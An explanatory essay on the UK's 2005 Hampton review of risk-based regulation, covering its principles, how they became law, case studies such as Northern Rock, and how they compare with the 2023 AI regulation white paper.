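# The Hampton principles of risk-based regulation and UK AI policy

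## What the 2005 Hampton review found and recommended

The Hampton principles are ten rules for how British regulators should inspect firms and enforce the law. They come from *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), a review the UK government asked the businessman Philip Hampton to lead. The central idea is that a regulator should work out which firms are most likely to do serious harm, spend its time on those, and largely leave the rest alone. The principles are relevant to artificial intelligence because the government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to existing regulators, a choice that closely matches one of the ten.

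Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, commissioned the review in the 2004 Budget to find ways to reduce the burden that inspection and enforcement put on business "without compromising regulatory standards or outcomes". The review covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together employed about 61,000 people on regulation and made more than 3 million inspections a year. The national regulators included the medicines regulator, the Financial Services Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Hampton left out the economic regulators, such as Ofgem for energy and Ofcom for communications.

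The review distinguished between two costs of regulation. Policy cost is what a firm spends on doing what a rule requires, such as buying a waste incinerator that the law prescribes. Administrative cost is what it spends on forms, inspections and proving that it complies. Hampton examined only administrative cost and left politicians to decide how much policy cost is worth bearing for cleaner air or safer food. An environmentalist and an industrialist may disagree about whether a factory should have to fit filters to its chimneys, but both should agree that the paperwork for monitoring them should cost no more than a proper risk assessment would require. This reasoning works well for duplicate forms but is weaker for inspections, because inspections also catch breaches, and cutting them can change how much protection the public gets.

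Most regulators already accepted the case for risk assessment, which estimates how likely a firm or activity is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, but fewer acted on it. Of the 63 national bodies, 36 told Hampton that they based inspection at least partly on risk, and only 25 of those offered any earned autonomy, meaning fewer visits or less paperwork for firms with good records. In 2002-03 local trading standards officers, who enforce the law on weights, measures and fair trading, inspected only 60 per cent of high-risk premises. They made 35,000 inspections at those premises and more than 71,000 at low-risk ones. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and waste, inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year.

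The burden of regulation fell most heavily on small firms. According to a NatWest survey that Hampton cited, two-person businesses spent over six hours a month per employee on regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in firms with more than 50 staff.

### The ten principles

Hampton published the principles as a plain list. Grouped by what they govern, they are:

| What it governs | Principle |
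|---|---|
| Targeting | Every regulator, and the system as a whole, should assess risk comprehensively and put resources where the need is greatest. |
| Targeting | Inspectors should not visit without a reason. |
| Burdens on firms | Firms should not have to supply unnecessary information, or supply the same information twice. |
| Burdens on firms | Regulations should be easy to understand, carry out and enforce, and drafters should consult all interested parties. |
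| Burdens on firms | Anyone making a new policy should consider how to enforce it with existing systems and data. |
| Advice | Regulators should give authoritative, accessible advice easily and cheaply. |
| Penalties | Regulators should quickly identify the few firms that persistently break the rules, and those firms should face proportionate and meaningful sanctions. |
| Design of regulators | Regulators should answer for their efficiency and effectiveness while remaining independent in their decisions. |
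| Design of regulators | Regulators should have the right size and scope, and government should not create a new one where an existing one can do the work. |
| Economic progress | Regulators should treat allowing, or even encouraging, economic progress as a key part of their job, and step in only when there is a clear case for protection. |

Several of these are addressed to ministers and departments more than to inspectors, because ministers and departments draft rules and set up regulators. Hampton wanted a new Cabinet Office unit, the Better Regulation Executive, to push the changes through and hold regulators to the principles.

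The principle on advice depends on the ones about targeting, because regulators were supposed to give advice in the time they saved by cutting needless visits. Many businesses seemed to need advice. In one Environment Agency survey, only 18 per cent of businesses could name any environmental law that applied to them, and half of the small firms that looked for advice on regulation failed to find it.

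The principle on economic progress concerns when a regulator should hold back, while the others mostly concern how to enforce a rule well and at low cost. Deciding when to hold back comes close to the political question of how much protection people should have, and Hampton gave no test for what makes a case for protection "clear".

### How risk assessment was meant to work

The review's first recommendation was to base all regulatory activity on a clear, comprehensive risk assessment. It was accompanied by nine criteria that together describe a procedure.

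Hampton wanted regulators to begin with evidence about each firm, using all the good data they could get. Besides their own inspection files, this included the firm's management systems, its record with other regulators and any outside accreditation. Of the businesses that answered the review's consultation, 78 per cent held some accreditation, but only 19 per cent said that regulators took it into account. A piece of data should count only if evidence shows that it makes a material difference to the outcome the regulator cares about.

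The assessment should then balance past performance against potential future risk and express the result simply, preferably as a number, which company managers and insurers can also use. Most firms told Hampton they preferred the certainty of a score, though some feared unfair results in borderline or unusual cases. Inspectors still have to use judgement, for example on the quality of a management system, but judgement should not dominate the score. They should apply the method uniformly and impartially.

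The review also recommended that the method be open to scrutiny, so that firms can argue about the weightings and see which improvements would earn them credit. Regulators should update scores as circumstances change and use them to redirect funding from activities that do little for safety. The assessment should take deterrence into account and always include "a small element of random inspection".

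Random visits test whether the risk assessment is valid, and they ensure that a firm tempted to break the law knows an inspector could turn up. If inspectors visit only firms with high risk scores, they find breaches only there, and the scores appear correct even if firms rated low-risk are breaking the law too. European rules already required the Rural Payments Agency to choose some farms for subsidy inspections at random, to check the inspection regime itself, and others by risk, to catch irregularities. Random visits don't break the rule against inspecting without a reason, because checking the scores is a reason. Hampton did not say what share of visits should be random.

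The review's model of good practice was the Environment Agency's Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal, or OPRA, which the agency introduced in 2003 for power stations, chemical works, larger waste sites and similar installations. The National Audit Office, in *Regulatory quality* (2008), listed its five parts:

- complexity, meaning what the site does, what it stores and what it could release;
- emissions, by type, quantity and impact;
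- location, including how close the site is to homes, sensitive habitats and water;
- operator performance, meaning management systems and enforcement history;
- compliance rating, meaning breaches of the permit and the damage they could have done.

For each part, a site received a band from A, the lowest risk, to E, the highest. Later versions added an F for compliance. The Environment Agency (2019) summed the five parts into one figure for total risk when it released the scores as open data. According to the Environment Agency's *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal (Opra for EPR) version 3.91* (2017), sites in the worse bands needed more "regulatory effort", which could mean visits, checks of information against the permit or audits of the management system. The bands also affected a site's charges. In the charging scheme that Hampton described, the agency multiplied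 a score drawn from OPRA by a fixed financial factor, so a better-run site paid less and had fewer inspections.

The owner of a chemical works beside a river and close to housing can do little about the bands for complexity and location, but can earn autonomy through the bands for operator performance and compliance by running the site well. The National Audit Office pointed out that how far good management should offset a dangerous process is a matter of judgement. In the food hygiene scheme of the same period, hazard could contribute up to 97 of the 197 points, current compliance up to 50 and confidence in management up to 50, and a different split would have sent inspectors to different kitchens.

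The Environment Agency withdrew OPRA in March 2019. The agency's *Opra for EPR* explains that the scheme's bands for complexity, emissions and location are now used only to work out how much a site's technically competent manager must attend.

Hampton wanted regulators to base information demands and penalties on risk, as well as inspections, an approach called risk-based enforcement. Lower-risk firms should fill in shorter forms, and penalties should reflect the risk of reoffending. The review drew on the "enforcement pyramid" from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, for the order in which regulators should use their tools. Persuasion forms the broad base of the pyramid, followed by inspection, enforcement notices and, at the narrow top, penalties. A regulator moves up only as far as the seriousness of the risk and the firm's own non-compliance require. Persuasion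 works better when the firm knows that stronger measures can follow.

A regulator moves up the enforcement pyramid largely in response to what a firm has done, whereas a risk score also counts the harm its activity could cause, however well the firm has behaved so far. In a scheme like OPRA, inspectors use the score to decide how closely to watch a firm, then decide how severely to enforce the rules based on its conduct.

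### Weights and measures: a worked example

The review's clearest case of misdirected effort was in trading standards. In 2002-03 officers checked 18,600 traders' weights, 10 per cent of the total, and found 6 per cent of them inaccurate. They checked 370,000 alcohol measures, 22 per cent of the total, and found 2 per cent inaccurate. Hampton suggested checking 20 per cent of the weights and 5 per cent of the measures, which would have cut inspections by a quarter of a million.

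The review did not say what would happen to the number of faults found. The published figures are enough to work it out, on the assumption that fault rates stay the same whatever the coverage:

| | Actual, 2002-03 | Proposed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights checked | 18,600 | 37,200 |
| Faulty weights found | about 1,100 | about 2,200 |
| Alcohol measures checked | 370,000 | about 84,000 |
| Faulty measures found | 7,400 | about 1,700 |
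| All inspections | 388,600 | about 121,000 |
| All faults found | about 8,500 | about 3,900 |
| Faults per 100 inspections | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Inspections fall by about 267,000 and each one is more likely to turn something up. But officers find fewer than half as many faults.

Hampton could still call this an improvement because most alcohol measures, by design, err in the customer's favour, while a wrong weight is more likely to cheat someone. Under the proposal, inspectors would find about 1,100 more faulty weights but miss about 5,700 more faulty measures. Judged on harm to customers alone, that is an improvement only if the average faulty weight matters at least five times as much as the average faulty measure. This is easy to believe if most faulty measures cost only the publican, and the saved inspections are also worth something. But the case for the change depends on a judgement of how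 bad each kind of fault is, which can't be derived from the fault rates.

On the same figures, officers could instead have checked all 186,000 weights and 5 per cent of the measures. Compared with what actually happened, this would have taken 30 per cent fewer inspections (about 270,000) and found about 50 per cent more faults (some 12,800). Better targeting finds more faults per inspection, but regulators still have to choose whether to use that gain to make fewer visits or to catch more breaches. The review's example used it to make fewer visits.

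The assumption of constant fault rates also favours the proposal. At 5 per cent coverage, an inspector checks a given measure about once in 20 years, compared with about once in five at 22 per cent, so some traders might take less care. This is why deterrence is one of the nine criteria.

### Forecasts, mergers and penalties

Hampton estimated that the whole programme could cut inspections by up to a third, or around a million a year, and the number of forms by perhaps 25 per cent. He generalised the inspection figure from the Environment Agency's waste sites, where a separate risk assessment scheme had cut visits from 125,000 a year to 84,000. The agency had started from a high level, with an average of 15 planned visits a year to each licensed site, more than its counterparts in France, Ireland or the United States. The comparison also does not measure whether the sites polluted more or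 less afterwards. The forecast for forms was even rougher, because nobody had figures for the forms that local authorities sent out.

The review attributed much of the waste to having too many regulators. Thirty-one of the 63 had fewer than 100 staff, and responses to the review's questionnaire suggested that the average business dealt with at least seven regulators a year. Fragmentation could also hide problems. Complaints about one telephone scam were spread so thinly across the country that nine weeks passed before any local authority realised it was national. Hampton proposed merging 31 regulators into seven by April 2009. Three would be enlarged versions of the Health and Safety Executive, the Food Standards Agency and the Environment Agency. The other four would be new bodies for consumer protection and trading standards, the countryside, animal health, and agricultural inspection.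 The review rejected some businesses' request for a single inspectorate covering everything, arguing that no inspector could understand the full range of rules.

The principle against new regulators can be read as a presumption that a good enough case can overturn, which would make it consistent with the four new bodies. The Better Regulation Executive was to oppose a new regulator if an existing one could do the task "effectively". In consumer protection, the Office of Fair Trading was an obvious existing candidate, but Hampton thought the arguments on balance clearly favoured a new body, which could give the job its whole attention. The review advised ministers to consult before deciding.

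The review's chapter on penalties shows that it was not simply deregulatory. One man took almost £60,000 to dump toxic waste that then cost £167,000 to incinerate, and the court fined him half of what he had earned. A waste company saved £250,000 by operating for two years without a licence and paid a £25,000 fine. A firm that thinks only of money will break a rule when the saving exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a fine that small, even certain prosecution would not have deterred the waste company. Fewer inspections make the problem worse. If a third fewer visits meant a third less chance of detection, fines would have to rise by half to maintain the same deterrent.

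Hampton called for higher maximum fines in magistrates' courts and for penalties that take away everything offenders gained from long-term illegal activity. He also recommended that every regulator be able to impose administrative penalties, which are fines that a regulator sets itself, with a right of appeal. Fifteen regulators already had this power, including the Financial Services Authority, which fined Shell £17 million in August 2004. The average fine in the magistrates' courts for a health and safety offence was £4,036.

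The government accepted all 35 recommendations in the March 2005 Budget. In *Hampton and the regulators*, a commentary on what the review meant for health and safety, Fidderman expected little upheaval at the Health and Safety Executive, which already worked much as the review advised, but worried that a third fewer inspections and a shift towards advice might leave it with fewer highly qualified inspectors and more of the cheaper awareness officers. Hampton's scheme, however, called for experienced, expert inspectors, because good targeting would send them to the firms with the most complicated problems.

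## How the principles became law and how they worked in practice

Parliament put part of Hampton's scheme into law with the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006. Over the next decade it passed two more Acts, and ministers issued two codes of practice.

| Law or code | What it obliges a regulator to do |
|---|---|
| Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, section 21 | Have regard to five principles: be transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent, and target only cases that need action. |
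| Regulators' Compliance Code (2007), issued under section 22 of the same Act | Have regard to the code when setting policies and standards or giving guidance. |
| Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 | Satisfy a minister that it will follow the five principles before it receives new powers to penalise firms. |
| Regulators' Code (2014), which replaced the 2007 code | Have regard to a shorter code, which begins with helping firms "to comply and grow". |
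| Deregulation Act 2015, section 108 (the growth duty) | Have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and act only where necessary and proportionately. |

The five principles in section 21 came from the Better Regulation Task Force, a government advisory body, while Hampton's own principles went into the 2007 code. According to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Legislative and Regulatory Reform (Regulatory Functions) Order 2007* (2007), an inspector deciding what to do about one firm must have regard to the five principles but not to the code, which applies only when the regulator decides its general approach. The government expected good policies to influence inspectors' work. Both duties cover only the regulatory functions that ministers list in an order.

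The 2007 code drew on seven of Hampton's ten principles. The other three concern how to draft rules, how to enforce new policies with existing systems, and when to create a regulator. Ministers and departments make those decisions, so a code for regulators could not cover them. The principle against new regulators, which matters most for AI, therefore never became a duty under either code, and governments follow it by choice.

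Hampton had also asked for a review of penalties, which the lawyer Richard Macrory carried out. He reported in *Regulatory Justice* (2006) that regulators relied too heavily on criminal prosecution. Prosecution is slow and expensive, so many breaches went unpunished. Macrory agreed with Hampton that a penalty should remove any profit from the breach, and thought it should also aim to change the offender's behaviour. In response, the 2008 Act let ministers give regulators the power to impose civil sanctions without a criminal trial. These include fines, orders to stop an activity or repair damage, and binding promises that a firm offers. Firms can appeal to a tribunal.

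### What a duty to have regard is worth

A duty to have regard to the code requires a regulator to consider it, but not necessarily to follow it. A regulator that ignores the code when writing its inspection policy breaks the law, and an affected firm can ask a court to review the policy. If the regulator considers the code but decides that something else matters more, it has usually complied, though the 2014 code says it should have evidence for departing from a provision and record its reasons.

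Courts can still give such codes some force. *Munjaz* (2005) concerned a high-security psychiatric hospital that checked on secluded patients less often than a national code of practice advised. The House of Lords held that a hospital should depart from that code only for cogent reasons, and upheld the hospital's policy because it had such reasons.

Few firms will take their regulator to court, so in practice the 2007 code's effect depends heavily on whether anyone else checks that regulators follow it. Businesses raised this worry when the government consulted on the code. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform answered "N/A" to the standard question of which organisation would enforce it. The department also assumed that the code and the five principles would deliver only 10 per cent of the largest possible benefits, and put the gain to business at between nothing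 and £45 million a year. The middle of that range is roughly a tenth of one per cent of the total administrative cost of regulation, which the government then estimated at about £20 billion a year. When the government later proposed a duty to report on compliance, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills acknowledged in its *Enterprise Bill* note that some regulators published nothing on how they had regard to the code.

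Regulators also accumulate duties. Carr (2026) reports in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that officials who tried to count the duties on Natural England, the wildlife and countryside regulator, gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr that they had so many duties that they could find one to justify almost anything. Carr declares an interest, having spent three years on proposals for a more ambitious bill, but the problem applies to any duty of this kind. If a regulator must consider hundreds of things and may decide how much each one counts, adding another changes little. The 2023 white paper proposed the same kind of duty for its AI principles.

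### From cutting paperwork to promoting growth

Economic progress was one of Hampton's ten principles, but the five principles in the 2006 Act do not mention it. Each later reform made it more prominent. In 2013 the government announced a growth duty for more than 50 non-economic regulators, including the Environment Agency (Out-Law, 2013). Parliament enacted the duty in 2015, and it took effect in 2017. Unlike the codes, it applies whenever a regulator exercises a listed function, including in individual cases.

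Official guidance presents the duty as compatible with protection, and Parliament approved a revised version of the guidance in April 2024, according to the UK government's *Smarter regulation* (2024). The same year, ministers extended the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and the water regulator Ofwat, economic regulators that Hampton had left out. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the duty applies to functions rather than whole organisations, so a regulator can be subject to it for only some of its work.

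The UK government's action plan of March 2025, *A New Approach to Ensure Regulators and Regulation Support Growth*, made complaints similar to Hampton's about too many forms, too much duplication and more than 100 bodies involved in regulation. The government set a target of cutting administrative costs by 25 per cent by the end of the Parliament. But the plan went further, arguing that regulators had become too averse to risk because they and politicians want to avoid criticism when regulation fails to prevent harm.

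Hampton's terms of reference were to reduce burdens without lowering standards. Asking regulators to be less averse to risk is different, because it may mean accepting more harm in return for more growth. That can be a reasonable choice, but better targeting alone cannot justify it.

Progress on cutting paperwork has been slower than the target requires. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) put the net savings identified by July at £2 billion a year, of which £1.5 billion had been delivered, against a target of £5.6 billion. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reported that in June the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had found that ministries lacked a "robust plan" for the cuts. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) counted ten cross-government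 initiatives since 2005 to reduce the cost of regulation. In a 2024 UK government survey, 47 per cent of businesses called regulation an obstacle to success, up from 45 per cent two years earlier. The survey measures opinion rather than cost, but it gives little sign that two decades of better regulation policy have satisfied businesses.

Ministers now want to strengthen the growth duty. In October 2025 they told Parliament that they would reform it so that regulators "must consider and promote growth" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill to do this. The Bill would give ministers a statutory power to issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator, and would require regulators to report on what they had done. It would also create powers for sandboxes, in which firms test products under temporarily relaxed rules.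 In September HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. The measures announced for the Bill do not include a new Regulators' Code.

A duty to promote growth would be stronger than a duty to consider it, but regulators would still have to balance it against their other duties. Carr doubts that it would change many decisions, since most regulators already support growth as far as those duties and their budgets allow. The steers could matter more, because they could settle what supporting growth means for regulators with very different jobs. A House of Lords committee had found this unclear, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*. Steers would also involve ministers more closely in regulators' decisions, which Hampton wanted to remain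 independent.

*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), by a former senior Treasury official and a former minister, proposes that the government measure policy costs as well as administrative costs and hold the total flat over this Parliament. It also calls for a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, 21 years after Hampton asked for the first one.

### What the 2008 reviews found

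The most systematic early check on Hampton's principles was a set of reviews of five large regulators: the Environment Agency, the Financial Services Authority, the Food Standards Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Office of Fair Trading. The National Audit Office ran the reviews with the Better Regulation Executive. After longer preparation, a team of four spent two weeks on each regulator in the summer or autumn of 2007. The teams interviewed staff and more than 150 business people, went out with inspectors, and read strategies and risk methods.

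The reviewers checked whether each regulator followed Hampton's principles and did not assess its wider effectiveness. Some of them came from the Better Regulation Executive, whose job was to promote the principles. A good result was therefore much stronger evidence that a regulator had adopted Hampton's approach than that the approach protected anyone.

The results were mostly good. All five regulators had improved their risk assessment. The Environment Agency had stopped monitoring and inspecting 500,000 low-risk waste producers and 23,000 businesses that take water from rivers or the ground, a change it expected to save industry about £15 million a year. The Health and Safety Executive had cut its forms from 127 to 54.

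Many firms nevertheless complained that regulators judged them by how dangerous their activity was and ignored how well they managed the risks. Some also thought regulators spent too much time on firms they already knew and too little looking for rogue firms that had never registered.

None of this answered the question behind Hampton's forecast, which was whether regulators could make far fewer inspections without loss of protection. The regulators found it hard to show that inspection worked at all. For example, workplace injuries had fallen, but researchers working for the Health and Safety Executive could not separate the effect of regulation from that of changes in the kinds of work people did. Regulators cannot measure what is lost by cutting inspections without a way to measure what inspections achieve.

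The National Audit Office reviewed the Health and Safety Executive in *Effective inspection and enforcement* (2008) and set out the executive's main problems in its summary of all five reviews. The executive was responsible for 850,000 businesses and made 47,000 inspections in 2006-07, an average of one visit per business every 18 years. In some sectors, large, visible firms had regular inspections while smaller ones had none. The executive admitted that it made poor use of information from complaints and past visits when choosing which businesses to inspect. Investigating accidents and complaints took up about half of its frontline resources.

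Since 2002 its inspectors had worked from "topic packs" on what evidence showed were the most common causes of injury and illness, such as falls, slips and stress. But some inspectors felt that the packs wasted their expertise, and they were unsure how far they could pursue other dangers they noticed on a visit.

### Objections to risk-based enforcement

A risk score that relies on past breaches and accidents is of little use for predicting rare disasters and no use for predicting new kinds. Suppose one chemical works has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade without an explosion and the second has a 90 per cent chance, so a clean ten-year record barely helps an inspector tell which one is ten times as dangerous.

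Defenders can reply that scores need not depend on a site's past record. Under OPRA, a hazardous plant with a clean record still scored badly for complexity and location. This is a good answer where engineers understand how an activity could go wrong, but it helps less with a new technology, because someone has to know which features are dangerous before they can be scored.

A second problem is that low-risk firms can go unseen for years, and many small risks can add up to a large one. A firm's rank also depends on which other firms are on the list. Because the Health and Safety Executive also had to deal with mines and heavy industry, it inspected many of its other premises only after an accident. A local council with a list of shops and offices would have ranked the same premises as high-risk and visited them regularly. A regulator with limited staff cannot visit every firm, but it can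 still reach low-risk ones through complaints, publicity campaigns and a few random inspections. These methods work only if the regulator uses the information it receives, which the executive was not doing well.

The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte were the most hostile critics. In *A Deadly Consensus* (2010) and related work on workplace safety, they argued that risk-based enforcement gave a respectable justification for a steep fall in inspections, investigations and prosecutions. They also argued that it wrongly assumed employers and workers want the same thing, when many employers will comply only if they expect to be caught where safety costs money.

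Hampton argued that tougher penalties would make up for fewer inspections. This is sound in principle, but a regulator could cut inspections at once, whereas it could not use the new civil sanctions until Parliament had passed an Act and a minister had made an order. The Environment Agency did not get these powers until 2010. Tombs and Whyte are right that deterrence could weaken in the meantime, though the available figures do not show how many people were hurt as a result. The research for the Health and Safety Executive explains why falling injury rates, which Hampton's defenders can cite, are not conclusive.

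The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black were friendlier critics. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) they argued that regulators should respond to more than a firm's compliance record. A firm that breaks a rule out of ignorance needs different treatment from one that has calculated that breaking it pays, even if their scores are the same. They said regulators should also consider their own institutional constraints, check how their tools work together, measure whether their approach is succeeding and change it when it isn't.

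Much of this is consistent with Hampton, who wanted regulators to update scores and test them. But judging attitudes is expensive because it takes skilled inspectors and repeated contact, and relying more on individual judgement makes it harder to treat firms consistently. Still, it is hard to argue against asking regulators to look for their own errors, and the 2008 reviews found that most regulators lacked evidence on which of their methods worked.

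### Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority rated each firm by how much damage its failure would do and how likely it was to get into trouble. It put Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage lender, in the high-impact group but rated its probability of trouble as low. After a full assessment in early 2006, supervisors set the next one for three years later, the longest interval available, and gave the bank no formal programme for fixing problems.

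Northern Rock funded most of its lending by borrowing on financial markets and selling packages of mortgages to investors, and relied much less on savers' deposits. In August 2007 those markets largely stopped working. In September customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank for well over a century. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The regulator's internal audit, published in March 2008, found too little contact with the bank, weak oversight by managers, too few staff and poor use of the available information. One reading is that the method was sound but supervisors applied it badly. The National Audit Office took a similar view, citing the episode as a reminder that "human error and misjudgement" remain possible however sophisticated the system.

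But the method made the error more harmful. A low probability rating reduced the attention paid to Northern Rock, even though its failure would do great damage, and the long interval between assessments meant that nobody was due to reconsider the rating as markets changed. The case supports the objection about rare harms and Baldwin and Black's point about regulators catching their own mistakes. It has little to do with low-risk firms going unseen, since the regulator knew that Northern Rock mattered. Afterwards, the regulator set minimum staffing and a shorter maximum interval between assessments for high-impact firms, however unlikely their failure seemed.

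The reviewers assessed the authority against Hampton's principles in the same summer and autumn as the crisis. They and their colleagues concluded that the five regulators were, on the whole, risk-based and proportionate, though a regulator could evidently be both and still miss the danger at a major bank.

### The South Wales E. coli outbreak

In September 2005, more than 150 people in South Wales fell ill in an outbreak of E. coli O157, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. Most were children, and one of them, five-year-old Mason Jones, died. The source was cooked meat that a butcher in Bridgend had supplied to schools.

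The Hampton review could not have caused the outbreak, which came only six months later, before the first code based on the review took effect in April 2008. The case is still a useful test of the review's ideas, because food inspectors were already using risk scores and placing some trust in firms' own safety systems.

A public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington reported in 2009 that the butcher had used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat, had an inadequate food safety plan, and had misled inspectors and falsified records. Council officers had visited the business repeatedly, but they failed to examine the plan properly, accepted assurances too readily and did not connect warning signs from earlier visits.

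More visits of the same kind might therefore have achieved little. Deception is a particular problem for a scoring system that gives credit for good management, because a firm that fools its inspector can also earn fewer inspections. Constant inspection did not guarantee good hygiene either. The inquiry also found long-standing hygiene failures at the abattoir that supplied the butcher, although the law required official inspectors to be present whenever it was operating.

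Pennington recommended that inspections normally be unannounced and that inspectors talk to employees as well as owners. He also recommended that regulators that chose "light touch" enforcement for a food business keep that choice under constant review.

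## What the 2023 AI white paper took from this tradition

In March 2023 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out five principles for AI and asked existing regulators to apply them, without new law. Ministers rejected a single AI regulator because they thought it "would introduce complexity and confusion" and conflict with existing expert bodies. Their decision is close to Hampton's principle against new regulators, but the white paper only partly follows his scheme.

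### How the framework works

The five principles describe how organisations should develop and use AI:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how it reaches decisions.
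- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Each regulator decides what a principle means in its own field and whether it needs to act. It then issues guidance and enforces the laws it already has. A firm that ignores a principle without breaking one of those laws faces no penalty, and a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its legal powers could lose in court.

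Regulators are supposed to judge each use of AI rather than the technology itself. The white paper's example is AI that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, which is fairly low-risk even in critical infrastructure. Ministers therefore refused to label whole sectors high-risk. They also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI, such as a chance to make heavy industry safer.

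The government itself would maintain a register of AI risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators, resolve conflicting interpretations and monitor whether the framework was working. Unless monitoring showed it was unnecessary, ministers expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but no government has introduced the duty.

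Ministers changed their position on unlikely risks between 2022 and the white paper. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), they said they would ask regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In the white paper, they planned a central risk team that would also monitor unlikely but very damaging events, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. That was an improvement, because a regulator that dismisses hypothetical risks will not prepare for a disaster that has yet to happen. But the team could only advise on such risks and had no powers over firms.

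### Is the link to Hampton cited or inferred?

The influence of this tradition on the 2023 AI white paper is mostly inferred, since the white paper mentions neither Hampton nor the growth duty. It cites the Regulators' Code twice, first saying that the government might update the code to close gaps, and then describing it as binding on nearly all regulators, although strictly they need only have regard to it. The code replaced the 2007 code, which drew on seven of Hampton's principles, so the citations are a documented but indirect link to Hampton.

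The sources ministers did name are much more recent. The UK government's *Digital Regulation*, a plan published in July 2021, told policymakers to consider non-regulatory measures such as technical standards before making rules. Its listed sources include work by the OECD, the consultancy PwC and the innovation charity Nesta, but not Hampton's review.

A year later the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport described its AI proposals as "aligned" with the Better Regulation Framework, the government's system for designing and assessing new rules. In a footnote, the department traced that framework to the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, which advised the prime minister in 2021 on regulation after Brexit. According to the Law Gazette, the taskforce wanted a "proportionality principle" to replace the EU's precautionary approach. Even when officials invoked better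 regulation by name, they traced it to Brexit rather than to the 2005 Hampton review.

The last influence came two weeks before the white paper. In the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended a sandbox in which several regulators would help AI firms together. Ministers accepted the idea. A later volume of the review examined the growth duty and advised on how to encourage regulators to take risks for innovation without compromising public safety.

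Similarity alone is weak evidence that the white paper drew on Hampton. Most governments say they want proportionate rules and less duplication, and officials could have arrived at both without reading Hampton. Using existing regulators is a more specific choice, but it was also the quickest and cheapest option.

### Comparison with the ten principles

| Hampton principle | In the white paper | Result |
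|---|---|---|
| Assess risk comprehensively and direct resources accordingly | Regulators assess each use of AI, helped by a central risk register, but do not score firms | Changed |
| No inspection without a reason | Nothing on inspection visits | Absent |
| No unnecessary or repeated demands for information | Regulators should coordinate to avoid duplicate requirements | Carried over |
| Clear rules, made after consultation | "Clear" is one of the framework's six intended characteristics, and the government consulted twice | Carried over |
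| Enforce new policies through existing systems | Regulators should fit the AI principles into existing monitoring and enforcement | Carried over |
| Accessible, cheap advice | Joint guidance from regulators and a sandbox offering tailored advice | Carried over |
| Quick, meaningful penalties for persistent offenders | No new penalties | Absent |
| Accountable but independent regulators | Regulators stay independent, while central government monitors how the whole framework performs | Changed |
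| Regulators of the right size, and no needless new ones | No new AI regulator, but no mergers either | Half carried over |
| Allow or encourage economic progress | Growth and innovation become the framework's leading aims | Strengthened |

Hampton's concern for small firms also appears in the white paper. Almost 90 per cent of businesses in the AI sector are small or micro, and ministers worried that inconsistent rules would drive many of them out of the market.

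Hampton proposed fewer inspections for most firms, with random checks and tougher penalties to keep them compliant. The white paper adopts the light touch without the random checks or the penalties. Data protection and financial regulators already have penalties of their own, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, cannot fine anyone. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport pointed this out in 2022 and decided that regulators did not need equal powers.

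Where Hampton proposed mergers to deal with fragmentation, the white paper relies on coordination.

Scored risk assessment would be hard to apply to AI. The Environment Agency could score a chemical works because the site needed a permit, so the agency knew where it was and what it stored. The white paper did not require firms to disclose that they use AI, so a regulator could not score the systems it did not know about.

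### Three different ideas about risk and rules

People often describe both the British and the European approaches to AI as "risk-based", although they work differently. It helps to separate three ideas:

| Idea | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Risk-based enforcement | Which firms a regulator checks first, and how closely |
| Legal risk categories, as in the EU AI Act | Which obligations the law attaches to a type of AI use |
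| Principles-based regulation | How precisely the rules are written |

The white paper uses the example of a fictional insurer that wants AI to set its premiums. Suppose two insurers buy the same pricing tool for car insurance. One has 3 million customers and a growing number of complaints, and the other has 20,000 customers and no complaints. Both have to obey the same rules, but under risk-based enforcement, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how insurers treat customers, would look at the large insurer first.

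Under the EU AI Act, the rules depend first on the kind of insurance. The Act classes AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals as high-risk, and sets requirements for its data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list. If both insurers used a similar tool for life insurance, it would be high-risk at both, however good their records.

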